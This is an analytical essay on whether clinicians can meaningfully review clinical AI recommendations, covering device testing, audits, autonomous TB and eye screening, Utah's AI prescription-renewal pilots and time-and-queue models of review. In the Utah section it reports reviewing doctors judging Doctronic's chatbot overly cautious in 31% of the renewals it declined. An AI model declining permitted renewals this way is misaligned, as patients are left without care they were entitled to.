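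Testing before sale needs to improve a great deal. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed unregistered studies, but only a large number of them would change the conclusion. FDA had at least reviewed these devices, whereas software that falls outside device regulation under Criterion 4 needs no clearance.

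Lunde warns that a product's FDA clearance often leads to its sale worldwide, including in poorer countries where nobody has tested it under local conditions. Agweyu and colleagues showed that such tests are possible by running theirs in 16 Kenyan clinics.

Even a good trial elsewhere may not predict how software performs in a particular clinic. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts the scholar Price's example of an algorithm that had learned to recognise features of the hospital where it was developed rather than patients' symptoms. A clinician elsewhere, seeing one patient at a time, would have had little chance of discovering this, but someone comparing the algorithm's results across many patients could. Price describes two layers of governance, in which national bodies set rules and test products, and local institutions oversee their use.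 *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, also warns regulators and buyers that permission to sell a product is not enough evidence that it is safe in their setting or fits their work.

Epic's sepsis model shows why such checks matter. Scientific American reports that later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better patient outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better. Either way, individual nurses dismissing false alarms could not have measured the model's accuracy, because that requires counting the cases it missed.

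Staffing belongs on the list because reviewing AI output takes time. Preston and colleagues argue that an organisation relying on clinicians to check AI output should treat the check as a safety-critical task and decide when it happens, how long it may take and what information the clinician can use. If a clinic saw forty patients a day and allowed two minutes to check one recommendation per patient, the checks would take 80 minutes, about as long as seven of the 11-minute visits in Kenya. The clinic would need more staff or have to see fewer patients.

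Many hospitals are more likely to use the time AI saves to see more patients instead. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a report from a JAMA summit on AI advises against this and argues that AI should reshape work around clinicians' needs rather than get more work out of strained staff. Wells and Park blame understaffing in American hospitals on cost-cutting, not on a lack of nurses. Africa's shortage is much worse, but WHO counts about 943,000 health workers without jobs there, which suggests that money for salaries is part of the problem too. Health ministries could improve both care and the safety of AI by hiring some of them.

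### Whether understaffed facilities could do it

Monitoring also takes people. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. According to FSU College of Nursing's summary, the guidance calls for regular reports to the hospital's board, closer monitoring of tools that inform clinical decisions, and a governance group that includes nurses, doctors, executives and specialists in compliance, information technology and cybersecurity. A large hospital can staff such a group, but a critical access hospital with one physician assistant on duty at night would struggle to, and a Kenyan clinic run by a clinical officer could not.

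Many American hospitals may be short of this capacity. Censinet, which sells risk-management services to hospitals, reports that 71% of hospitals use predictive AI and 18% have a mature governance structure. The company benefits if the gap looks wide, and "mature" is open to interpretation. National figures also don't show which hospitals lack governance, although small ones have the fewest people to provide it.

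*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the software after launch. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends when software goes live, because a hospital may have a monitoring committee that its published study doesn't mention. Still, hospitals that publish such studies are probably better resourced than most, so understaffed ones are unlikely to do much more.

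Monitoring may well be a better main safeguard than bedside review, but few studies have shown how well it works in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research on AI after it enters use, found limited direct evidence on monitoring live systems, and it describes institutions' capacity to do it as uneven and underdeveloped.

Audits might be easier to make affordable, because software can choose which records a doctor reads. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 288 past emergency visits from nine hospitals in one American health system. It selected patients who had either gone home and returned within 72 hours to be admitted, or gone to an ordinary ward but needed intensive care within a day. Two doctors independently read each record for missed chances to make a correct or timely diagnosis,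 and found 39 cases. Six language models then read the same records and estimated the probability of a missed diagnosis.

| | Returned within 72 hours | Moved to intensive care within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 191 | 97 |
| Missed diagnoses found by doctors | 21 | 18 |
| Model that saved the most time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
| Records a doctor could skip | 99 | 43 |
| Estimated time saved | 8.2 hours | 3.6 hours |

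At about five minutes per record, one doctor would need 24 hours to read everything. With the models' help, she would need 12.2 hours and still find at least 80% of the missed diagnoses in each group, though she could fail to find up to seven of the 39. If she read a random half of the records instead, she would expect to fail to find about 19, so the screening does much better than chance.

The saving is an estimate, since no doctor worked from the shorter list. It is also a favourable one, because Marks and colleagues chose the cut-off for each model and the best model for each group using the same records on which they measured the saving. When asked for a plain yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 86% of the missed diagnoses among returning patients but only 56% among those who moved to intensive care. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would still need to test them on its own records.

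The doctors were looking for missed diagnoses in general, not for bad advice from AI. A small clinic could audit AI recommendations in a similar way, but its auditor would rarely come across an error. Suppose again that the software is wrong once in a hundred recommendations and that a clinic sees forty patients a day, five days a week. Two of its 200 weekly recommendations would be wrong. An auditor who spent 50 minutes a week reading ten random records would come across a wrong recommendation about once every ten weeks. She might not recognise it, since the doctors in the American study agreed on only 82% of records.

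Sixteen such clinics could pool their audits. One person would read 160 records in just over 13 hours a week and see one or two wrong recommendations, enough to notice within a few months if the software kept making the same mistake. This could be a part-time job for someone at a health ministry or a clinic network, which would be much more realistic than asking every clinical officer to audit her own work after a full day. The auditor would need access to the records, though, and many clinics keep some of theirs on paper.

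### The reply from the bedside

Nurses and doctors who defend bedside review base their case on what the person in the room can see. A white paper from ANA-New York (2026), a nurses' association, calls the nurse "the last line of defense" and says she should question an AI output that doesn't seem "quite right", just as she would question an odd order from a doctor. In American Nurse, a nurse called Maria describes an alert about a patient who was recovering: "The machine saw numbers. I saw a person getting better."

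The argument behind these examples is that tests and audits measure how software performs across many patients. They can show that a dose recommendation is right 99 times in 100, but they can't supply a fact missing from one child's record, such as the earlier rash after penicillin.

This is a stronger argument for keeping the clinician's check than for making it the main safeguard. Maria now responds more slowly to alerts, after three false alarms in a month. Clinicians at the bedside may also miss patterns that software detects. In an interview in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of a heart rate that rises from 87 to 125 over six hours. A model can connect that rise with a borderline fever, a nurse's free-text note and an old infection that the patient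 forgot to mention. Goettl is enthusiastic about such models, but he also wants working triage nurses involved when hospitals redesign triage.

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of respondents to a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, said physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Physicians may want this authority without having time to use it. Wanting it is also slightly at odds with the AMA's request that others share responsibility, although a doctor could reasonably accept blame for ignoring an allergy but not for a flaw in the software's training data.

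That distinction narrows the disagreement considerably, because Preston and colleagues accept that clinician review can be part of oversight, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues object mainly to relying on it as a failsafe. Both positions allow clinic staff to keep checking. The clinical officer in Nairobi could remain responsible for checking the facts about her own patient, while people outside the clinic test whether the software works for Kenyan children.

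But she has to check them. If she accepts the advice without asking about allergies, the clinic loses the information that defenders of bedside review want to protect, even if she is required to click "accept".

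## The view that some recommendations should go without case-by-case review

Suppose a van with an X-ray machine screens 1,000 adults for tuberculosis (TB) in a month, in a district that has no radiologist. Ten of them have the disease. A radiologist in the capital has time to read 200 of the images. If a human must read every image before anyone acts on it, the radiologist will probably see two of the ten patients' X-rays that month, and the other eight patients will wait. If software reads all 1,000 images and catches nine cases in ten, nine patients can go for a follow-up test.

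In this hypothetical district, the software would find more cases than the radiologist even if it read X-rays less accurately. If she never made a mistake, she would still find only two cases for every nine the software found, because she can't get to the other images. A rule that requires review protects patients from the software's errors, but it also delays care for everyone the reviewer can't reach. Where reviewers are scarce, the delay can cause more deaths than the review prevents. Harm from delay is also harder to notice, because people don't file incident reports about unread X-rays.

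Some executives at well-staffed American hospitals have reached a similar conclusion. At a conference in April 2026, Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer at Stanford Health Care, said a human in the loop is "just not feasible — or even necessary — in every instance", as paraphrased in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. As one modest example, he said physicians are not going to check every summary and citation that an AI produces. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine, on the same panel, called reliance on human vigilance unsustainable and added that "there are not enough humans".

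Unreviewed software compares better with no care in some uses than in others. If the software misses a case of TB, the patient is roughly where she would have been without the van, although a clear result may falsely reassure her. If software recommends amoxicillin for a child who is allergic to penicillin, he could end up worse off than with no treatment. This difference probably helps explain why the best-established examples of unreviewed software are in screening.

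### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Since 2021, WHO recommendations have allowed computer-aided detection software to read digital chest X-rays "in place of human readers" when health workers screen people aged 15 and over for TB, or triage those who may have it. The software gives each image a score, and patients who score above a threshold set by the screening programme get further testing. A lower threshold catches more TB but sends more healthy people for tests.

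WHO's 2014 target for a TB triage test was to catch at least 90% of people who have the disease (sensitivity) and clear at least 70% of those who don't (specificity). A test that just met the target would flag 306 of the van's 1,000 adults, of whom nine would have TB. A laboratory test can then clear the other 297, but the tenth person with TB, whom the software cleared, gets no second check.

Evaluators set a threshold for the software and compared its specificity at that threshold with that of human readers in the same studies. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives ranges instead of a single estimate because the results could not be pooled across products or evaluations. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

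WHO (2025) lists the recommendation as maintained in its guideline on TB and other illnesses. The original evidence covered three products, which have since had new versions, and many competitors have appeared. In June 2025 WHO announced that it was approving six products. EATG, a European HIV patients' group, reposted the notice as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). A country that wants to use the software can therefore choose from products that WHO has assessed, an option most clinics lack for their decision-support tools.

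### Eye screening in Bangladesh

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but screening can prevent most of this loss of sight. In 2018 FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for the damage in photographs of the eye. It was the first diagnostic AI authorised to work without a physician's review at the point of care. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 patients, and its manufacturer accepts liability by contract. FDA's examination here takes the place of the clinician's review, which is the reverse of the arrangement in Criterion 4.

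*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of an FDA-authorised system of this kind in a crowded eye clinic in Bangladesh. The clinic had three specialists and saw about 54 patients a day. The researchers randomised 105 clinic days, and eligible patients with diabetes had the AI exam on all of them. On the 54 control days, all of these patients still saw a specialist. On the other 51 days, patients whom the AI cleared could go home without seeing one.

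| | AI days | Control days |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the AI exam | 494 | 499 |
| Visits completed by AI alone | 331 | 0 |
| Visits by patients with diabetes completed per specialist hour | 1.59 | 1.14 |
| Visits by all patients completed per specialist hour | 4.05 | 3.36 |
| Treatments for diabetic eye disease scheduled per day | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Completed visits by patients with diabetes rose by 40% on the AI days. Specialists saw these patients at the same rate with or without the AI, about 1.12 an hour, so the whole increase came from the 331 people who didn't need to see a specialist. The patients whom specialists did see on the AI days had more complex problems, which is a better use of a specialist's time.

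Some of the 331 were probably sent home wrongly. Measured against human graders, the AI had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0% in this population, which implies that it cleared five or six people who had disease needing referral. In a clinic with more demand than it can meet, these missed cases have to be weighed against the benefit to patients who were seen in the freed places. The trial can't show whether the benefit outweighs the harm, because it measured completed visits rather than saved sight, and the number of treatments scheduled did not rise. Abramoff has ties to the company that makes the system. Abramoff and colleagues also urge caution in applying the result to other diseases and clinics.

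### Less review instead of none

In the most impressive trial often cited for this view, a radiologist still read every scan. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomised about 106,000 women to this standard or to screening with AI. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted the scans into those for one radiologist to read and those for two. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

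A radiologist still read every scan. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

This is good evidence for selective review, since the second reader's time went to the scans where the AI's score suggested it was most needed. It is weaker evidence for leaving out the first reader, because every scan still had one. Selective review would also do little for a district with no radiologist. If every scan still needs at least one reading instead of two, the number of readings can fall by at most half, and the Swedish programme is already close to that limit.

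Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, go further and argue that AI should act alone on cases that meet set criteria for delegation and leave the rest to clinicians. Zoe Porter and Tom Lawton, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the one that warned of clinicians becoming "liability sinks". The two positions are reasonably compatible. If a clinician can't really check an output, one can either give her the means to check it or stop claiming that she has checked it.

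### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical software into five levels according to who authorises an action. They assign a level to each task in its workflow rather than to the whole product, so the same software could be at one level for vaccination reminders and another for insulin. The last column of the table below applies their levels to the child with a cough.

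| Level | What the software does | For the child in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Supplies information | Shows the pneumonia guideline |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends | Suggests amoxicillin and a dose |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action for a person to authorise | Fills in the prescription and waits |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within limits, without authorisation for each case | Issues the prescription if he meets fixed criteria |
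| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts it | Follows him up and changes the drug if he does not improve |

Liu and Liu want an "autonomy safety case" to support any authority the software has by linking it to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks. The kind of evidence should change with the level of authority. At A1, a clinic needs to know that the advice is good and that clinicians can judge it. At A2, the software prepares an order for the clinician to authorise. Liu and Liu require that authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so the clinic would also need evidence that clinicians review each order before authorising it. Moving to A3 requires evidence about the software alone: how often it is wrong among this clinic's patients, how bad those errors are, and whether it reliably passes unsuitable cases to a person.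 At A4, testing single decisions would no longer be enough, because an early mistake could affect weeks of treatment.

Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, and their worked examples do not show that delegation is safe. But a clinic that is officially at level A2, but where the clinician approves every prescription without reading it, is in practice at A3 without the evidence that A3 requires. Someone who wants to drop case-by-case review could fairly say that many clinics have already dropped it, and that doing so openly would at least require someone to test the software first.

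### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing prescription renewals without case-by-case review. Its Office of AI Policy can relax state rules for a company for a limited time, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using a chatbot to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The chatbot asks about the patient's medicines and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews it or refers the patient to a doctor. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment.

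Two more pilots have similar plans. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes one run by Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions and must send a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) covers Nolla Health, whose app issues first prescriptions for acne creams. In each pilot, doctors first review every case before the prescription is issued, then review cases afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

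| | Review before release | Review afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | Random sample |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Weekly sample |

The Doctronic numbers come from Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second stage, in which the company checks 10% of cases. Doctors were still reviewing every request seven months after the launch.

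In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The doctors thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has begun an independent evaluation.

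Neither 91% nor 97% agreement would get Legion past its first stage, which requires 98%. Falling short of that threshold may reflect how agreement is measured as much as the quality of the software. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other, so two doctors might not reach 98% either.

Agreement is also a crude measure of danger. Suppose doctors reviewed 1,250 renewals and found none that would have seriously harmed a patient. A standard statistical rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases, implies that the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. At 10,000 renewals a year, that would mean serious harm to 24 patients. Later sampling might detect such a rate, but only after patients had received the drugs.

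Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it began and asked the state to halt it. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah has since taken several drugs off the list. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but a clinician was authorising every renewal at that stage, so this is little evidence of how the system would perform alone.

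Utah is now drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the 24 November draft, which would confine systems that act without "meaningful review" to the sandbox. The draft lists five arrangements that don't count as meaningful review, including checking only a sample and approval by a clinician too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the output properly. FDA's rule has no comparable provision. Under Utah's draft, software that writes prescriptions for a hurried clinician to approve might count as autonomous. Whoever controls an autonomous system could be sued for malpractice as a healthcare provider can, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability.

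### How far the successes carry

TB screening, eye screening and mammography each involve one question about one image, and a laboratory test, an expert grader or a biopsy can later show whether the answer was right. Most treatment advice lacks these features. For the child in Nairobi, the software has to distinguish pneumonia from malaria and a cold, choose a treatment, and allow for facts that may not be in the record. If he recovers, that doesn't prove the antibiotic was necessary. High accuracy on retinal photographs is therefore no reason to expect high accuracy on treatment advice like this.

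Those who favour delegation can reply that much of medicine can be divided into narrower tasks. Nolla's system can only select from approved treatment pathways, and it excludes severe acne and all oral drugs. Software can also ask for missing facts. A chatbot that asks every parent about penicillin allergies would not skip the question out of fatigue, and the Utah office has heard anecdotally that Doctronic's chatbot takes a more thorough history in some cases. This argument is fair for allergies but weaker for breathing rate, which somebody still has to count.

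Accuracy measured in one place may also not hold in another. The American trial of eye screening found a specificity of 90.7%, and the Bangladeshi one 84.0%. At face value, the share of healthy patients with a false alarm rose from about 9% to 16%, though the comparison is inexact because the two studies judged the AI against different standards. Abramoff and colleagues could report the local figure because they had an expert grade the local images. A TB programme can likewise test the software on its own patients and adjust the threshold, and facilities can audit a sample of cases afterwards. These checks take some time from qualified staff, though much less than reading every image, and have to be repeated when the developer releases a new version.

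Someone then has to treat the patients the software finds. Pfeffer warned against scanning every patient for a disease when there are no appointments to manage it, and Adusumalli asked how long a patient flagged by a heart algorithm would wait for an ultrasound. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia already has an AI that finds possible neurological conditions in old MRI scans faster than its staff can deal with them. The van would need 306 follow-up tests to find its nine patients, and if the district's laboratory can run only 100 a month, most of the benefit disappears. Pfeffer's answer is to "do the calculation before we roll something out" and add capacity where it is short. Quick results may also help patients get follow-up care. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised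 trial in which autonomous screening raised both the share of young people who had the exam and the share who went on to see an eye specialist.

Much also depends on whether patients would otherwise get no care. Doctronic's founders argue, according to Axios, that the greatest risk is relying on a health system that can't meet demand. Some rural patients in Utah may well go without their blood pressure pills because they can't get an appointment. But many others could have a telehealth call with a doctor instead of using the chatbot, and an adult with mild acne would have to wait. The argument is much stronger for the district with no radiologist, but the prescribing pilots are running in a rich country, where the doctors needed for close supervision are easier to find.

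The Nairobi clinic falls between the two. It has a clinician, so the child still gets her judgment if she doesn't follow the software. Her judgment may be unreliable, as WHO's figures on diagnosis and treatment in Africa suggest, and software that did better alone would help many of her patients. But she is already in the room and can ask about the rash. Whether to skip her review therefore depends on how many minutes it would take and how many errors it would catch.

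## How much time review takes, and how much there is

The 11-minute median visit in the Kenyan trial is short for a rich country, but many patients elsewhere get less. A 2017 review of 67 countries, described in *Are primary care consultations in Trinidad patient-centered?*, found that average primary care consultations ranged from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden. In 18 countries, home to about half of the world's people, patients spent five minutes or less with the doctor. Both extremes date from the early 1990s. A 2015 study found about two minutes in Bangladesh, and studies from 2015 and 2016 found averages of two minutes or less in China, India and Pakistan.

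That review covered only doctors, but the people using the software in understaffed clinics often aren't doctors. *Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) also included nurses, midwives, pharmacists and other health workers, and used only studies published since 2017.

| Countries by income | Average visit (minutes) | Likely range of the average | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
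| High | 21.5 | 18.7 to 24.2 | 124 |
| Upper middle | 10.0 | 8.0 to 12.0 | 20 |
| Lower middle | 9.8 | 6.6 to 13.0 | 18 |
| Low | 8.6 | 5.5 to 11.7 | 4 |

The figure for low-income countries comes from only four studies, and results varied so much everywhere that no average reliably describes a particular clinic. After adjusting for the type of health worker and visit, Murphy and colleagues found that patients in the two richer groups of countries still got about six minutes more than those in the two poorer groups.

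National averages vary similarly. General practitioners average 20 minutes per consultation in Switzerland, 17 in Canada and 15 in Australia, according to *General Practitioner Time Availability Per Inhabitant Per Year*. *Association of waiting and consultation time with patient satisfaction* reports 12.1 minutes in Peru, where the health ministry recommends 15 to 30. The Trinidad study found 8.5 minutes in one group of health centres, nearly twice the 4.6 minutes measured in the country 20 years earlier.

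### A visit that is already full

Clinicians already have more to do in a visit than they can fit in. Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, used US survey data to simulate a typical primary care doctor's 2,500 adult patients. They estimated that giving those patients all the care that guidelines recommend would take the doctor 26.7 hours a day, including more than ten hours of counselling, mostly about diet and weight.

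If nurses, dieticians and counsellors did everything they were qualified to do, the doctor would need 9.3 hours. Under favourable assumptions, including only 1,500 patients, she would need 4.5. These totals depend on rough guesses, such as ten minutes per visit for each chronic disease. But even if they are well off, a doctor working alone would still have far more recommended care to provide than she could manage. Porter and colleagues infer that many doctors skip some of this care, shorten it or work late.

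When an overloaded clinician reviews software advice, it takes time from other work that may also help the patient. The software may also add to the workload, because a reminder about an overdue test creates work even if the clinician accepts it at once. An understaffed clinic is unlikely to have a dietician to take over the counselling, so its clinician's workload is closer to that of a doctor who works alone.

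Patients can be short of time as well. *Nurses’ experiences implementing clinical practice guidelines* reports interviews with primary care nurses in Eswatini about detecting and managing chronic kidney disease. The nurses said high patient numbers kept them from following the guidelines in full. One added that many patients rely on hospital transport and are often in a rush, which limits how thoroughly she can assess them.

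### How long clinicians spend on alerts

Electronic records log when an alert appears and when someone closes it. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, used these logs to time 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics in North Carolina. They left out drug interaction alerts, which they could not time accurately.

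Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, studied inbox alerts about the medicines of older patients who had just left hospital. Doctors could open these alerts when they liked. In *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts*, pharmacists worked through alerts about overlapping opioid orders, and their times include fixing any problem and writing it up.

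| What the clinician did | Time |
|---|---|
| Closed a pop-up on a hospital ward | 2.4 seconds (median) |
| Closed a pop-up in an outpatient clinic | 3.6 seconds (median) |
| Closed a pop-up about patient safety | 5.2 seconds (median) |
| Read an inbox alert without going on to the patient's record | 15 seconds (median), 26 seconds (mean) |
| Read an inbox alert and went on to the patient's record | 64 seconds (median), 106 seconds (mean) |
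| Assessed an opioid alert and found nothing to change | 5 minutes (mean) |
| Assessed an opioid alert and contacted a colleague | 21 minutes (mean) |

The pop-up times look far too short for independent review, but many of the pop-ups didn't need any. Some asked for a missing weight, and one reminded the clinician to offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes. The safety alerts are more informative. One strongly discouraged injecting contrast dye for a scan because the patient's kidneys were working poorly. Five seconds is enough to read that warning, but not to look up the kidney results and consider whether the scan is worth the risk, unless the clinician already knows the patient well.

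Clinicians also sped up over time. When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, the median time they spent on it fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds in the third, and stayed there. They may have learned to read the alert faster, or stopped reading it. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* treats a dismissal within one second as a sign that the physician probably hadn't read the alert, but a median of six seconds fits either explanation. A hospital that times reviews only in the first weeks after a launch will probably overestimate how long they take later.

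Doctors came closer to a real review with the inbox alerts, going straight to the patient's record after 34% of them. They did so after 55% of alerts that recommended a change in medication and 28% of those that only gave information, so doctors seem to look further when an alert recommends an action. These data are from 2010 and 2011, and Amroze and colleagues stopped counting after five minutes, so the longest reviews are recorded as shorter than they were.

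The pharmacists' times show how long a thorough check can take. These checks also led them to change the orders of 77% of the 60 patients whose records they examined.

None of these alerts included an AI's explanation of its reasoning, which would probably take longer to read. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations in which British doctors used mock AI tools while actors played the patients. The doctors wanted to know where the AI's numbers came from, but too much information distracted them from the patient.

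### Editing what an AI has drafted

AI scribes offer another way to measure review time, because the clinician has to check and sign each draft. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) examines one such tool in 14 American emergency departments. The 164 clinicians used it for some patients and not for others, so the researchers could compare each clinician's work with and without it.

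The study found no evidence that clinicians spent less time editing notes when they used AI. The median was 19.2 minutes per note with AI and 18.4 without. For a typical clinician, the difference was about 10 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from a minute less to a minute and a half more. Yet clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with AI. One possible explanation is that they spent less time typing and more time reading.

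The comparison covers only editing time. For an ordinary note, timing began after the clinician had written or dictated the first version, so the AI could still have saved her time on that version. Kashiouris and colleagues also did not check whether the finished notes were accurate, so it is unknown whether those 19 minutes were enough to catch the scribe's errors.

### Review as a share of the visit

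If a clinician reviews r recommendations in a visit, spends t minutes on each, and the visit lasts V minutes, then review takes up this share of the visit:

share = r × t / V

Suppose the time to review one recommendation, t, is 1.5 minutes. This assumed value lies between the median and the mean for doctors who followed an inbox alert into the patient's record. Three recommendations then take 4.5 minutes, which is 41% of an 11-minute visit and 90% of a 5-minute one. The table compares this 1.5-minute review with a five-second look, about as long as clinicians at Duke spent on a safety alert, and with the five minutes pharmacists took when nothing needed changing.

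| Length of visit | Three quick looks (5 seconds each) | Three reviews (1.5 minutes each) | Three thorough checks (5 minutes each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5% | 90% | 300% |
| 8.6 minutes (low-income average) | 3% | 52% | 174% |
| 11 minutes (Kenyan trial) | 2% | 41% | 136% |
| 21.5 minutes (high-income average) | 1% | 21% | 70% |

A quick look fits into any visit, but it will usually amount to nominal review. A thorough check of three recommendations doesn't fit into an 11-minute visit. Visit length matters most for the 1.5-minute review. This review is possible in a rich country, though it takes a substantial amount of the visit, but it is close to impossible in a 5-minute visit, even for routine decisions, which FDA's exception for urgent decisions doesn't cover.

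The formula can also show how much time a clinic could spare for review. If a clinician can use a tenth of her visit, she has 66 seconds in an 11-minute visit and 30 seconds in a 5-minute one. If the software makes one recommendation, 66 seconds would cover a typical look at the record. If it makes three, she has 22 seconds for each, or 10 in the 5-minute visit. Software that makes one recommendation when it matters is therefore much easier to review than software that comments on everything.

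The formula probably overstates the extra time in some visits. For the child with a cough, a good clinician would ask about allergies and check the breathing count even without the software. Three recommendations for one patient may also depend on the same facts, so checking all three may take less than three times as long as checking one. But the formula leaves out the time the clinician spends acting on what she finds, such as recounting the breaths or ringing a colleague.

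### Thirty seconds in a full clinic

Even a short review can greatly increase waiting times in a busy clinic. Suppose one clinician sees patients in the order they arrive. An average of ten patients arrive each hour, at random times, and visits average five minutes but vary widely in length. She is busy for an average of 50 minutes per hour. She needs the other ten minutes to catch up when several patients arrive together or a visit runs long.

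In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait depends on the average visit length, s, and the share of her time that visits fill, written ρ (the Greek letter rho):

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With five-minute visits, ρ is 50/60, or 0.83, and patients wait 25 minutes on average. If she adds 30 seconds of review per patient, ρ rises to 55/60, or 0.92, and the average wait rises to about 60 minutes. The review takes five minutes an hour, which is half of the time she had for catching up.

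| Patients per hour | Share of time busy before review | Average wait before review (minutes) | Average wait with 30 seconds of review (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 67% | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 83% | 25.0 | 60.5 |

With five patients an hour, the same review adds about a minute to the wait. A hospital that tests its software in a quiet clinic could reasonably conclude that review adds almost no delay, then find that it causes long delays in a full clinic.

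At ten patients an hour, one minute of review per patient would leave the clinician no time to catch up, and the queue would keep growing. If each review took 1.5 minutes, 65 minutes of work would arrive every hour. After eight hours, the clinician would have at least 40 minutes of work left, or about six patients.

The model unrealistically assumes that patients keep arriving at the same average rate, that nobody leaves before being seen, and that the clinician never hurries. Its waits are long-run averages, and a clinic that opened with an empty waiting room would close for the day before waits grew that long. Visits in the model also vary a great deal in length. If every visit took exactly the average time, both waits would be half as long, about 12 and 30 minutes, but the wait would still more than double.

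The clinician would probably hurry, because it is easier to take the 30 seconds from elsewhere in the visit than to stay late or send patients home untreated. If she takes them from the history, she may not ask about penicillin, and then she has less information for reviewing the recommendation. She could also skip the review.

Skipping doesn't always save time, though. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians who postponed a pop-up about smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the pop-up came back.

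### Whether software can pay for its own review

These sums include the time that software adds but not the time it may save elsewhere. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) studied 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. When physicians used an AI scribe, they spent 72.6 fewer seconds per patient on documentation during their shifts. That is about four-fifths of the time needed for a 1.5-minute review. A physician who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes.

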